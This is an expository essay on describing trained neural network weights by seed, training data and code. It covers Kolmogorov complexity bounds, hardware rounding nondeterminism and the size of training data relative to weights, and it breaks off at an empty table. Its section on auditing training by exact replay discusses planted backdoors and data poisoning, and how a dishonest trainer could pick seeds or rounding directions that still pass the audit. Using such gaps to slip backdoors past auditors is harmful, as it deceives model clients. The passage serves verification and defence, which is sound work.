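# Describing trained neural network weights by random seed, training data and training code

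## Background: the description length of strings, weights and functions

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers called weights. Training starts with random weights, then repeatedly runs examples through the network and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, often many thousands of times. If all the random choices come from a pseudorandom generator that starts from one short number (the seed), and the arithmetic runs identically each time, then the seed, the dataset and the training code determine every bit of the final weights. Anyone who has these three things, together called the training recipe, can delete the weights and recompute them.

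The recipe is therefore a description of the weights. How long it is, and whether we can learn anything from its length about what the network has memorized or learned, are questions for algorithmic information theory, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin founded independently in the 1960s.

### Weights as a string of bits

A computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits, so a network of N weights at b bits each is a string of N × b bits. Meta's language model Llama-3.1-405B has 405 billion weights in BFloat16, a 16-bit format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (roughly how big the number is) and seven for the mantissa (its leading digits). Its weights take up about 6.5 trillion bits, or 810 gigabytes. Below, "the weights" means a network's exact string of bits, and training is a computation that outputs it.

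The string can be compressed somewhat losslessly. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (Zhang, Sui and colleagues, 2025) reports that several language models use only around 40 of the 256 possible exponent values, and use them so unevenly that each 8-bit exponent carries about 2.6 bits of information. The paper's compressed format gives common exponents short codewords and rare ones long codewords, and leaves signs and mantissas unchanged. This shrinks Llama-3.1-405B from 812 to 551 gigabytes, or about 11 bits per weight. *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar 11 to 12 bits per BFloat16 weight for models from 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters.

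Compressing weights this way can't save much more. *NeuralZip* (2026) reports 6.97 bits of information in the 7 bits of mantissa, and coding the exponents in groups of four saves at most another 0.43 bits per exponent. This kind of compressor can barely shrink the sign and mantissa, which make up half of every stored weight.

### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. The conditional complexity, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest such program when it can also read a second string y, whose length is not counted. Ten thousand 1s in a row have a small K because a one-line loop prints them, and the first billion binary digits of π do too because a short program can compute them. If y is a copy of x, then K(x|y) is only a handful of bits, however complicated x is. Each program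 must mark its own end, so that a machine can read two of them back to back and detect where the first one stops.

The choice of programming language hardly affects the length of the shortest program for a long string. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) gives the standard argument. Putting a Java compiler written in LISP in front of the shortest Java program for x produces a LISP program for x, so K in LISP exceeds K in Java by at most the length of the compiler. The same argument works in reverse. A one-megabyte compiler would be 8 million bits long, about a millionth of the length of the Llama string. It would be far longer than a 50-bit string, so the exact K of such a short string is not meaningful. Formulas in this subject include "+ O(1)" for such constants, which do not depend on the strings involved.

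No program can compute K for every string. Suppose a million-bit program could. A slightly longer program could then go through all strings in order, compute K for each, and print the first one whose K is at least two million. This is a contradiction, because a program barely over a million bits long would have printed a string that, by the definition of K, no program shorter than two million bits can print.

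Upper bounds are easy to find, though, because a compressed file plus its decompressor is a program that outputs the original. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) makes this point for networks. The 551 gigabytes above, plus a small decompressor, are therefore an upper bound on K for the Llama weights. Lower bounds on particular strings are very hard to prove. Chaitin proved that every formal system has a limit L such that the system cannot prove K(x) > L for any specific x. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) notes that L is often no more than a few thousand bits, while frontier models hold terabytes. Any figure for the complexity of a real network will therefore be an upper bound or an estimate.

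Most strings have no short description, which can be proved by counting. There are fewer than 2^(n−k) programs shorter than n − k bits, and each outputs at most one string, so fewer than one in 2^k of the n-bit strings can be shortened by more than k bits. For example, fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. If a fair coin is tossed a million times, almost certainly no program much shorter than the record of the tosses will reproduce it.

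The failure of compressors to get below 11 bits per weight does not show that trained weights are incompressible. If every weight in a newly initialized network of Llama's size is a pseudorandom draw from a bell curve, a compressor that assigns a codeword to each exponent would use close to eight bits per weight on signs and mantissas alone, or hundreds of gigabytes in all. The generator and its seed output the same string and fit in a few kilobytes. Tan and colleagues describe their measured entropy as a lower bound for any lossless encoding, but it bounds only codes that treat the weights of a layer as separate draws from one histogram, and K is not restricted to such codes.

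### Rules for combining descriptions

Computation adds little complexity. If f is a computable function and K(f) is the length of the shortest program for it, then

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + O(1).

The complexity of f(x) is at most about the complexity of x plus that of f, because running the shortest program for x and feeding its output to the shortest program for f produces f(x). For example, squaring a random million-bit number gives a two-million-bit number, but its complexity is still about a million bits, because the instruction to square it takes hardly any space. Training is also a computable step, so the same inequality bounds the complexity of the weights by that of the seed, data and code.

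For pairs of strings there is a chain rule:

K(x,y) = K(x) + K(y|x), up to a logarithmic term.

Half of it is obvious: describe x, then describe y with x already in hand, and the pair is done. The surprising half is that no cleverer joint description can beat this by more than a logarithmic amount. Kolmogorov and Leonid Levin proved that. Péter Gács later sharpened the error to O(1) by putting x*, the shortest program for x, where the formula above has x:

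K(x,y) = K(x) + K(y|x*) + O(1).

The two versions differ because x* determines both x and K(x), and K(x) is in general not computable from x. The logarithm appears because writing down a number no bigger than n takes roughly log n bits. For the Llama string, log n is about 43, so an error of some small multiple of 43 bits is negligible in a total of trillions.

The information that y holds about x is the saving it brings:

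K(x) − K(x|y).

*Kolmogorov's Algorithmic Mutual Information Is Equivalent to Bayes' Law* (2019) recounts Kolmogorov's reason for the name. Being given y can't make x harder to output, so any drop in description length can be credited to y. By the chain rule, the quantity also equals K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y), again up to logarithmic terms, which is symmetric in x and y. So x and y hold the same amount of information about each other, and we can call it the information they share.

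Let x be 1,000 random bits, and let y be the first 500 bits of x followed by 500 new random bits. Each string has a complexity of about 1,000 bits. Together they have a complexity of only about 1,500 bits, because they share 500 bits of information. Given y, describing x takes another 500 bits.

Kolmogorov used a map to illustrate how one object can hold information about another, in a passage that Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) quote in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*. A map holds a lot of information about a region of the earth's surface, but the fine structure of its paper and ink has nothing to do with the fine structure of the ground. The same paper proves that applying a function f to x can increase the information shared with y by at most K(f), up to a constant.

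### Averages, and codes in two parts

Claude Shannon's information theory, which came first, measures the same kind of thing on average over a random source. If a source emits outcome x with probability P(x), its entropy is

H(X) = Σ P(x) log₂ 1/P(x),

and the best code for the source needs between H and H + 1 bits per outcome on average. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.47 bits per toss, so a record of 1,000 tosses needs about 470 bits on average. The counterpart of shared information is mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the average entropy left in X once Y is known.

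For any computable distribution P, the average of K(x) under P is at least the entropy H and at most H + K(P) + O(1), where K(P) is the length of the shortest program that computes the probabilities. Grünwald and Vitányi also cite a result that every linear inequality that holds for entropies holds for Kolmogorov complexities up to logarithmic terms, and vice versa, so arguments about one can usually be adapted to the other.

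Entropy and Kolmogorov complexity can differ greatly for a single object. If P puts all its probability on one very complex string, the entropy is zero because the outcome is certain, but K of that string is very large. The theorem relating the two still holds because K(P) is just as large. A deterministic training run also has zero entropy, since a fixed recipe can produce only one set of weights. Kolmogorov thought that probabilities suited a stream of congratulatory telegrams but doubted that they suited a novel, and a particular trained network is more like the novel.

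Shannon's codes and Kolmogorov's programs meet in the two-part code, which describes data x by first spelling out a model H and then encoding x with the help of that model:

L(H) + log₂ 1/P(x|H).

L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and L(D|H) is the number needed to describe the data given the model. The minimum description length principle, due to Jorma Rissanen, is to choose the model with the smallest total. For example, if 900 of 1,000 coin tosses came up heads, stating the bias to reasonable precision takes maybe ten bits and the tosses then take about 470. The total is around 480 bits, compared with 1,000 for recording each toss directly.

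When the model is a neural network, the data term is the training loss in bits, summed over the whole dataset. The model term is harder to measure. Finzi and colleagues warn that counting the bits used to store the weights can greatly overstate the information in them, especially when the network is large and the dataset is small.

DeMoss and colleagues describe the extreme case of a model that is only a lookup table of the data. The data term falls to zero, but the model term grows to the full entropy of the data, so the total stays the same. A network that memorizes moves bits from the data term to the model term in the same way. Finding the smallest possible total also doesn't determine how to divide the description between the two terms. Grünwald and Vitányi show that K(x) itself equals, up to a constant, the length of the best two-part description of x, in which one part specifies a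 machine and the other its input, and in general many splits are available. Choosing the split that puts the regularities in one part and the accidents in the other requires a further criterion.

### Weights and the function they compute

The weights of a network can be far more complex than the function it computes from inputs to outputs. The complexity of the function is the length of the shortest program that returns the network's output on any input. The weights together with the code for the architecture (how the layers connect) make such a program, so K(function) ≤ K(weights) + K(architecture) + O(1). There is no similar upper bound on K(weights) in terms of K(function), because many weight settings compute the same function. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) gives the example of a two-layer network W₂σ(W₁x) in which σ acts on each hidden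 neuron separately. Reordering the rows of W₁ and the columns of W₂ to match leaves the function unchanged. If σ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero, so does multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive factor and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts d! orderings and d free scale factors for a hidden layer of d neurons. With d = 4,096, the choice of ordering alone can hold log₂ d!, or about 43,000 bits, without affecting the output (rounding errors aside). The gap can be much wider. If W₂ is zero and W₁ is filled with coin flips, the weights are incompressible but the function is the constant zero. DeMoss and colleagues use this gap when they measure complexity. They replace the weights with a coarser set whose loss stays within a chosen tolerance and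 compress that set. This gives compression ratios 30 to 40 times better than naive methods, but the result bounds the complexity of the coarser network, not that of the original weights.

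## The bound: how seed, data and code determine the weights

For the exact string of weights, the recipe gives an upper bound in a few lines. Write s for the seed, D for the dataset, T for the training code and W for the final weights, so that W = T(s, D). Take the shortest program for each of the three inputs and put them one after another behind a short driver. The driver runs the first program and keeps its output as the training code, does the same for the seed and the dataset, then runs the code on the other two and prints the result. Every program marks its own end, so the driver needs no separators. All of this together is a program that prints W and stops, and the shortest program for W can't be longer than it:

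K(W) ≤ K(s) + K(D) + K(T) + O(1).

This is the recipe bound. The O(1) is the driver, which is the same few instructions for every network.

Now supply the dataset for free. The driver reads D where it would otherwise have had to generate it, and K(D) drops out:

K(W|D) ≤ K(s) + K(T) + O(1).

This is the conditional recipe bound. Both are only upper bounds and can be far too high. For example, with a learning rate of zero, the final weights are the initial weights, so the data contribute nothing, no matter how large the dataset is.

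A program can also contain the weights themselves. This takes N × b bits for N weights of b bits each, plus a few dozen bits to state the length, so the recipe bound is useful only when it is lower. For example, consider a network with a million 32-bit weights, trained on the four possible examples of exclusive or (output 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1). Listing the weights takes 32 million bits. The recipe should take far fewer, since the data are a dozen bits and the rest is code.

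Large language models are the opposite case. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 1.61 billion BFloat16 weights that the company Gensyn trained on 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The weights take up 25.8 billion bits and the training text takes trillions, so listing the weights gives a tighter bound on K(W) than describing the seed, text and code. If the text is already given, though, the description only has to include the seed and the code.

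### The size of the code

T has to contain everything that affects the trained weights apart from the seed and the data. That means the architecture, the training loop, the hyperparameters (settings a person chooses, such as the learning rate), the number of steps, every library function the loop calls, and the hardware's rounding rules.

Most of these take few bits to specify. OPEN-1B trained for 80,957 steps, a number that fits in 17 bits, and fifty hyperparameters at 32 bits each would come to 1,600 bits. Training ten times longer adds only three or four bits, because K measures a program's length, not its running time.

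Interventions during the run need no separate entry in the recipe if a rule in the code triggers them. OPEN-1B's trainer skips five steps whenever the gradient (the vector of proposed weight changes) gets too large. This happened twice, and replaying the run repeats both skips. If an engineer had lowered the learning rate by hand halfway through, the recipe would have to include the new value and the step at which it changed.

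Libraries make up most of the length of the training code. In 2026, OpenAI ran a contest to train the best language model that fits in 16 megabytes, a limit that covered the weights and the training code together, according to *What Parameter Golf taught us*. The documentation on Mintlify lists the baseline entry's training script at 47,642 bytes and its compressed weights at 15,815,847 bytes, so the code is 0.3% of the total. But that total leaves out PyTorch, a standard library for training networks, which the script relies on. According to the project page of *llm.c*, PyTorch takes up 245 megabytes and the Python interpreter another 107, or 2.8 billion bits together. Counting both would make the code over twenty times longer than the baseline's compressed weights.

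But a particular run needs hardly any of PyTorch. *llm.c* trains GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with about 1,000 lines of C. Karpathy's *microgpt* trains a miniature version with 200 lines of Python that call no outside libraries. He describes whatever a full-scale trainer adds as "just efficiency," which matters a great deal in practice but doesn't affect K.

*Large Text Compression Benchmark* provides code sizes in bytes that include the libraries. It ranks data compression programs by the size of the compressed file plus the size of the zipped decompressor. One entry, Bellard's *NNCP*, trains a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, while it compresses and decompresses. Its program is 628,955 bytes, or 5.0 million bits.

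NNCP would not reproduce OPEN-1B, which has a different architecture and different rounding, so five million bits is a rough estimate for that model, not a bound. The estimate is probably too high, since Bellard wrote NNCP to compress well and run fast, not to be as short as possible. Even so, it is about 5,000 times smaller than OPEN-1B's weights.

The corpus might shorten the code further, because about 12% of OPEN-1B's training mix is source code. If one of the 332 million documents is a suitable trainer, a program given the corpus as input can refer to it by a 29-bit document number.

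### Fine-tuned networks

Many networks don't start from random weights. Fine-tuning takes a network that somebody has already trained and trains it further on a smaller dataset, so the starting weights W₀ are a fourth input to the computation. Given only the fine-tuning data D₁, the bound becomes

K(W₁|D₁) ≤ K(W₀) + K(s₁) + K(T₁) + O(1),

and K(W₀) can be by far the largest term. In one experiment, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1.1 million tokens of Shakespeare. The text comes to less than 18 million bits at 16 bits per token. The starting weights, 117 million of them at 32 bits, come to 3.7 billion. Someone who had the Shakespeare, the seed and the code but not the original GPT-2 could not get anywhere near the final weights.

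We can remove K(W₀) in two ways. We can give the program W₀ along with D₁ as input, without counting the length of either, so the bound covers only what fine-tuning added. Or we can replace W₀ with its own recipe, so that the program first pretrains and then fine-tunes. The program then needs both datasets as uncounted input, and the bound includes the lengths of two seeds and two pieces of code.

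### The random bits that a seed replaces

OPEN-1B and microgpt both use the seed 42. Karpathy sets microgpt's seed in a single line of the program. The number 42 takes six bits, plus a few more to mark its end. A typical seed is a 32-bit or 64-bit number.

The random choices generated from the seed take far more bits to write out than the seed itself. OPEN-1B's initial weights are drawn from a bell curve, and their signs and mantissas alone would take around 13 billion random bits. A dataset of n examples can be ordered in n! ways, so writing out one order directly takes log₂ n! bits, as Schwartzman (2021) notes in *SGD Through the Lens of Kolmogorov Complexity*. For 50,000 examples, this is about 708,000 bits. Training usually passes over a small dataset many times and reshuffles it before each pass (an epoch), so 100 epochs would take about 71 million bits.

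The random number generator that expands the seed is part of the code, and every machine has to use the same one. Donaghy and colleagues point out that a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU produce three different sequences from the same seed. Their generator computes the random number at position i directly from the seed and i, so the numbers don't depend on which chip draws them or in what order.

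If the random bits come from a physical source, such as thermal noise in a circuit, there is no seed. The recipe must then include the bits themselves, since they almost certainly have no shorter description. For a network like OPEN-1B, the conditional bound would rise from a few million bits to more than 13 billion, about half the number needed to list the weights.

You might hope that training washes this randomness out. Schwartzman's paper contains an argument that it need not. If each training step is small enough relative to how quickly the gradient changes, no two different sets of weights can lead to the same result on the same batch of examples. The previous weights are then recoverable by searching for the only ones that fit, and by repeating this we can run the whole of training backwards. So given the batches B in order, the final weights determine the initial ones:

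K(W₀|B) ≤ K(W|B) + K(T) + O(1).

If W₀ contains 13 billion truly random bits, so does W, to within the length of the code. The argument requires the condition on the gradient to hold for rounded arithmetic too, an assumption Schwartzman concedes might seem a bit strong. Real rounding can map different weights to the same value, which loses some of the starting randomness.

Shuffling can also leave traces in the weights. In one of Schwartzman's toy cases, a network halfway through an epoch correctly classifies every example it has already trained on and misclassifies the rest. Anyone with the dataset and this network can tell which half came first. The order within each half must still be described, but knowing the split shortens the description of the shuffle by about n bits, or 50,000 of the 708,000. With a pseudorandom shuffle, the weights still separate the two halves, but the whole order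 has a description no longer than the seed and the code.

### Randomness as an extra term in the bound

The bound appears in *Chaitin-Kolmogorov Complexity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Pearlmutter and Rosenfeld, 1990), which starts with the nearest-neighbour classifier. This classifier labels a new point by looking up the most similar training examples. Anyone with the program and the training data can build an identical classifier, so its complexity can't exceed the combined complexity of the data and the program.

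Random initial weights can add information to a trained network that came from neither the data nor the program. Pearlmutter and Rosenfeld showed this with exclusive or, a problem that a network with a single unit can't solve. If all its weights are zero, the network outputs ½ for every input, with a mean squared error of ¼. It can reduce the error to ⅙ by separating one of the four inputs from the rest, getting that one right and outputting ⅔ for the other three. Nothing in the data favours any of the four inputs, so the random starting weights determine which one the network separates. This adds up to two bits of information to the result.

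The amount can be much larger than two bits. In Pearlmutter and Rosenfeld's more extreme example, a learner trained on a million examples ends up computing the parity of 32 bits (whether the number of 1s is odd) with 10,000 exceptions. Nearly all of the 4.3 billion possible inputs are missing from the training set, so chance determines most of the exceptions. Specifying 10,000 inputs out of 4.3 billion takes about 200,000 bits. Pearlmutter and Rosenfeld distinguished two ways that chance can affect what a network computes. If the network can't fit all its examples, chance can affect which ones it gets wrong, and if it has spare capacity, chance can affect its outputs on inputs between the examples.

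Their bound adds a term for this. In the notation used here, with f for the function that the trained network computes,

E[K(f)] ≤ K(D) + K(T) + H(f|D),

where E is the average over the random choices and H(f|D) is the entropy of the function that training produces from this dataset. The reason is that the code and the data determine how probable each function is, so a program can name the one that came out with about log₂ 1/P(f) bits, and the average of this is the entropy. (The paper prints the last term as minus the entropy. This looks like a slip, because the argument only works if randomness makes the bound larger.) Pearlmutter and Rosenfeld suggested that weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, and early stopping help networks generalize because they leave less to chance.

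They also proposed removing the extra term by training many networks from different random starts and averaging their outputs. The average need not be more complex than a single network, because the program and the data determine the average over all possible random starts. Its complexity is therefore at most K(D) + K(T) plus a short instruction to replicate and average. A finite number of networks approximates this average.

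To test this they trained 20 networks and lost three to a disk failure. Each of the remaining 17 had two inputs, 20 hidden units and one output, and only the initial weights differed. The task was to tell whether a point in the plane lay to the right or left of a vertical line. There were 200 training points, and Pearlmutter and Rosenfeld had flipped each label with a probability of 10% and then moved each point slightly at random. These were the errors:

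| | Training errors (of 200) | Test errors (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Single networks, mean | 6.1 | 223 |
| Single networks, range | 3 to 13 | 205 to 254 |
| Average of the 17 | 4 | 200 |
| Network without hidden units | 31 | 169 |

The average of the networks did better on the test set than any individual network, as predicted, but I doubt that complexity explains much of this. If a computer draws the initial weights from a generator with a 32-bit seed, there are at most 2³² possible outcomes, so H(f|D) is at most 32 bits. The bound for a single network is then within about 32 bits of the bound for the ensemble, and it's hard to see how 32 bits could account for 23 extra errors in 1,000. A more ordinary explanation is that averaging cancels the errors that differ between networks, whatever their complexity.

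The last row of the table shows a network without hidden units, which can only draw a straight line. It made 169 errors, about as many as the true rule (170). The ensemble fitted at least 27 of the 31 training points that the straight line got wrong, most of them presumably due to noise, but it did worse on new points. All 17 networks trained on the same noisy data, so averaging over random starts can't remove the effect of that noise.

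### What choosing a seed can convey

Choosing a seed by its results can add information to the weights. Suppose an engineer trains networks with seeds 1 to M and keeps the one that does best on a separate validation set. Given the training data, the code and the chosen seed identify that network, so its weights can be described with log₂ M bits plus the length of the code. The choice can therefore add at most about log₂ M bits of information about the validation set to the weights.

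With M = 1,024, this is ten bits. If the labels of ten validation examples are set by coin tosses, each network has a 1/1,024 chance of predicting all ten correctly, and there is a 63% chance that at least one of the 1,024 networks does. An engineer who picks that network has encoded the ten labels in the seed, but the network would still have only a 50% chance of predicting an eleventh. Choosing hyperparameters works the same way, so picking one of eight learning rates can convey three bits.

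Bernstein and Yue (2021), in *Computing the Information Content of Trained Neural Networks*, take this to its limit and let the choice do all the learning. Draw complete sets of weights at random, with no training at all, until one of them happens to fit every training example. The seed and the number of draws identify the solution. If a random network fits with probability p, the search takes 1/p draws on average. The chance of needing more than 1,024 times the average is below one in a thousand, so with a probability of over 99.9% the number of draws fits in

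log₂(1/p) + 10 bits.

Suppose the training set has 1,000 examples with two possible labels, and one random network in 2¹⁰⁰ fits them all. Then a typical solution can be described in about 110 bits, plus the seed and a short program. The solution therefore can't contain a table of 1,000 arbitrary labels, which would take 1,000 bits. If the labels are coin tosses, the average chance that a random network fits them is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and writing down the number of draws needed to find a fit takes about 1,000 bits, as many as the labels themselves.

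This description bounds K(W) without including the dataset. The data affect it only through the number of draws, which contains all the information about the labels. If the data are given, the program doesn't need that number, because it can test each draw and stop at the first one that fits. This is the conditional recipe bound with "guess and check" as the training code. Nobody could carry out 2¹⁰⁰ draws, and real training finds its solutions differently. Bernstein and Yue expect their results to carry over to any training method that picks fairly typical solutions, so applying them to a particular method assumes that it does.

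### When one recipe gives different weights

The bound assumes that W = T(s, D), meaning that training with the same seed, data and code always produces exactly the same weights, but on ordinary hardware it often doesn't.

The cause is rounding, which makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. BFloat16 keeps eight significant bits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. If we add 1 to 256, the result rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 does the same. If we add the two 1s together first and then add 256, we get 258. A graphics chip splits each long sum across thousands of threads, and the order in which it combines the partial sums depends on the model of the chip and can depend on memory delays.

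These differences begin in the last bit, and training amplifies them. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites a finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing a single bit of the initial weights can lead to a very different final network. Srivastava and colleagues trained the same networks on three types of NVIDIA chip, with the same software, the same seed and every deterministic option switched on. Repeated runs on one type of chip gave identical weights, but each type gave different weights from the other two.

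A run that repeats exactly on one type of chip still satisfies the bound if T includes that chip's rules of arithmetic. The public standard doesn't cover all of these rules. *Hawkeye* (2026) explains that Tensor Cores, the parts of NVIDIA chips that multiply matrices, add up numbers in ways specific to each implementation. Imitating them in software would lengthen the code by the same amount however long the training run. But if the order in which numbers are added depends on which thread finishes first, no rule determines the result, so the recipe has to record what happened, as it would with coin tosses.

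According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), PyTorch's deterministic mode guarantees identical results only within one release on one platform. To get the same bits on different chips, developers have to standardize every operation whose result could vary. *Verde* (2025) introduced RepOps, a library that does this by controlling the order of floating-point operations, and Gensyn used it for OPEN-1B. RepOps adds numbers in the same order on every chip. It always rounds a product before adding it to something else, a rounding step that some chips would otherwise skip, and it replaces extremely small numbers with zero because Apple's chips do so. Donaghy and colleagues also had to make the order of the training text independent of the number of chips, and to fix the order in which 48 chips combine their gradients.

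Making training reproducible slowed it considerably. On the full cluster, OPEN-1B trained at about a fifth of the speed of an optimized PyTorch version. The reproducible version used 8-bit numbers for most of its multiplications, which narrowed the gap. On a single machine, with both versions using 16-bit numbers, the optimized version was twelve times as fast. Partly because training was slow, Gensyn trained OPEN-1B on a tenth as much text as was used for the comparable model OLMo 2 1B, and OPEN-1B scores worse on most benchmarks.

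Other work suggests that reproducibility can come with a smaller slowdown. *Taming Bitwise Behavior* cites a system, used for running networks rather than training them, in which fixing the order of sums reduces matrix-multiplication speed by about 20%. It also reports that the training software for DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese language model, is deterministic from end to end. *CertiSum* (2026) presents a method for training with 4-bit numbers. Products of such short numbers can often be added without rounding, in which case the order makes no difference. The method checks when this is so and uses slower exact arithmetic otherwise. It gives identical results on AMD and NVIDIA chips and is often faster than ordinary 16-bit training, though this is partly because 4-bit training is faster to begin with.

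### Recording the rounding decisions

Srivastava and colleagues found a way to get the same weights on different chips without fixing the order of every sum. Each chip calculates in 64-bit precision and rounds to 32 bits after each layer, which usually removes the small discrepancies between chips. Occasionally a value lies so close to the boundary between two 32-bit numbers that one chip would round up and the other down. Whoever trains the network therefore keeps a log of rounding directions, and anyone who repeats the run on another chip follows the log in these cases. With this method, they got exactly the same weights on all three types of chip tested.

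The log is then one more input to the computation, so it adds one more term:

K(W) ≤ K(s) + K(D) + K(T) + K(log) + O(1).

As stored, the log for GPT-2 takes up about 20 megabytes per training step after compression. The Shakespeare run had roughly 2,150 steps, so its log would total around 43 gigabytes. That is about 90 times the size of the weights, so a bound that includes the whole log is useless.

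Almost none of the log is needed, though, because the second chip had to correct an average of only about 21 values per step, out of some 92 million. Identifying one value among 92 million takes 27 bits, and one more bit gives the direction of the correction, so a list of the corrections needs about 600 bits per step and 1.3 million bits for the whole run. That is far less than the 3.7 billion bits of the weights, and also less than the estimate for the code. Coarser rounding shortens the list further, and Srivastava and colleagues needed no corrections in their tests when they rounded values to 27 bits or fewer.

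Keeping the log added 20% to 40% to training time, beyond the time added by calculating in higher precision. The tests covered only networks of up to 117 million weights, each trained on a single chip, and training across many chips was left to future work.

### Checking claims about training data by replay

People usually make training exactly reproducible so that they can check what a network was trained on. A company that trains a model for a client could add examples that spread misinformation, or plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. If training is exactly reproducible, an auditor can repeat the run with the declared seed, data and code and compare the resulting weights with the company's.

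Srivastava and colleagues organize the comparison so that settling a dispute takes little computation. At regular intervals, the trainer computes a hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that changes completely if any bit changes, and combines all the hashes into one. The auditor does the same while replaying the run. If the combined hashes match, the audit ends. If they don't, the two parties find the first hash that differs by repeatedly halving the part of the run they need to search, which takes about 17 comparisons for a run as long as OPEN-1B's. A judge then only has to repeat the training between two neighbouring hashes.

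Repeating the whole run is still too much work for most people. Gensyn published OPEN-1B's dataset, a checkpoint of the weights every 100 steps, and a hash for every step. A volunteer can replay a single step of the 48-chip run on one ordinary computer, and many volunteers could together replay all 80,957 steps. Computing the hashes took around six seconds per step, and a typical step lasted 28 seconds.

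Earlier methods allowed for hardware differences by accepting weights that matched only approximately. Srivastava and colleagues cite several papers showing that such checks can be fooled. Donaghy and colleagues add that a few examples can be enough to plant a backdoor, so a check that tolerates small deviations may miss it. Exact replay tolerates no deviation, and one undeclared example would almost certainly change at least one bit of the weights and therefore their hash.

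The rounding log gives a dishonest trainer back a little freedom. If the trainer knows the auditor's chip and finds n values close enough to a rounding boundary, rounding each one in either direction will pass the audit, so the trainer can choose among 2ⁿ networks and convey up to n bits through the choice. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this can't produce an arbitrary backdoor, since all of those networks come from the declared data and settings. They also found that changing the chip made less difference than changing the order of the data, which clients normally accept without question. They still list deliberate manipulation of rounding logs as an open problem.

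An auditor also needs access to all the inputs. For a fine-tuned version of a secret model, these include the starting weights, so the scheme works only with auditors whom the owner trusts with them. A successful replay shows only that the declared recipe outputs these weights. The declared data may be biased or harmful, and the trainer may have picked the seed. Someone who ran a million seeds and declared only the best one would pass the audit, and the seed could contain up to 20 bits of selection.

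## How large the data term is

Training text makes up nearly all of a large language model's recipe, since the seed and the code are negligibly small by comparison. For most language models, the text makes the recipe much longer than a plain list of the weights.

### The break-even rule

Take a network with N weights, stored at b bits each, that trains on n tokens of text. Suppose a compressor can shrink the text to h bits per token. Listing the weights takes Nb bits, and the recipe takes about nh bits if we ignore the seed and the code. The recipe is shorter only when nh < Nb, or

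n/N < b/h.

So the break-even point is b/h training tokens per weight, regardless of the network's size.

A common value for b is 16. For example, *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes training in BFloat16 throughout.

A language model can serve as a compressor, so we can estimate h from its loss. If the model gives the next token a probability of p, arithmetic coding can store that token in about log₂ 1/p bits. The average loss, in bits, is the compressed size per token. In *Nothing from Something* (2026), two networks the size of the smallest GPT-2 reach training losses of 2.9 and 2.99 on web text, or 4.2 and 4.3 bits per token, assuming the usual natural logarithms. Decompression also requires the model's weights, which at 32 bits each add about 0.4 bits per token for a corpus of 9 billion tokens, but almost nothing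 for a corpus of trillions. Larger models predict text better, so 4 bits per token is a reasonable round figure.

With b = 16 and h = 4, the limit is 4 tokens per weight. Language models usually train on far more. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) follows a result by Hoffmann and colleagues in using 20 tokens per weight as the compute-optimal ratio, the one that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. At that ratio, the data take 80 bits per weight, five times as many as listing the weights.

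Other plausible values don't change this result. Using 32-bit weights raises the limit to 8 tokens per weight, and compressing BFloat16 weights to 11 bits lowers it to 2.75. For the recipe to be as small as 16-bit weights at 20 tokens per weight, the text would have to compress to 0.8 bits per token.

Measurements agree with the rule. Qiu and colleagues trained networks with 100 million weights on 2 billion tokens, which is also 20 tokens per weight, and used each network to compress its own training data as it learned. The compressed data was longer than the weights, even with each weight stored at 32 bits.

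Some short runs fall below the limit. One run in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) uses the design of Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, but only 1 billion tokens, or 1.7 per weight. The text takes about 4 billion bits and the weights 9.6 billion, so the recipe is less than half as long as the list.

### Published language models

Olmo 3 7B has 7 billion weights, which take up 112 billion bits, or 14 gigabytes. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil et al., 2026) puts its pretraining text at 5.93 trillion tokens. At 4 bits per token, the text takes up 23.7 trillion bits, or about 3 terabytes, which makes the recipe about 210 times as long as the weights. For the recipe to match the weights in length, the text would have to compress to one bit for every 53 tokens, far more than any text compressor can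 achieve.

Training repeatedly on the same text adds nothing to the data term, because the program only has to loop over it again. Published token counts often include these repeats. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) notes that the 300 billion tokens used to train the Pythia models amount to about 1.5 passes over their deduplicated corpus of 207 billion tokens. Researchers at Stanford repeated their data far more when they retrained a set of GPT-2 models. According to *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026), these models processed 209 billion tokens from a corpus of only 9 billion. The smaller models, with 124 million weights, processed about 1,700 tokens per weight, but the corpus contained only 73 tokens per weight, which is still 18 times the limit.

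The table below compares several models, assuming 4 bits per token and 16 bits per weight. The counts for Llama 3 and the larger Qwen3 model come from *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), and those for the smaller Qwen3 model from *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025).

| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Tokens per weight | Length of data relative to weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
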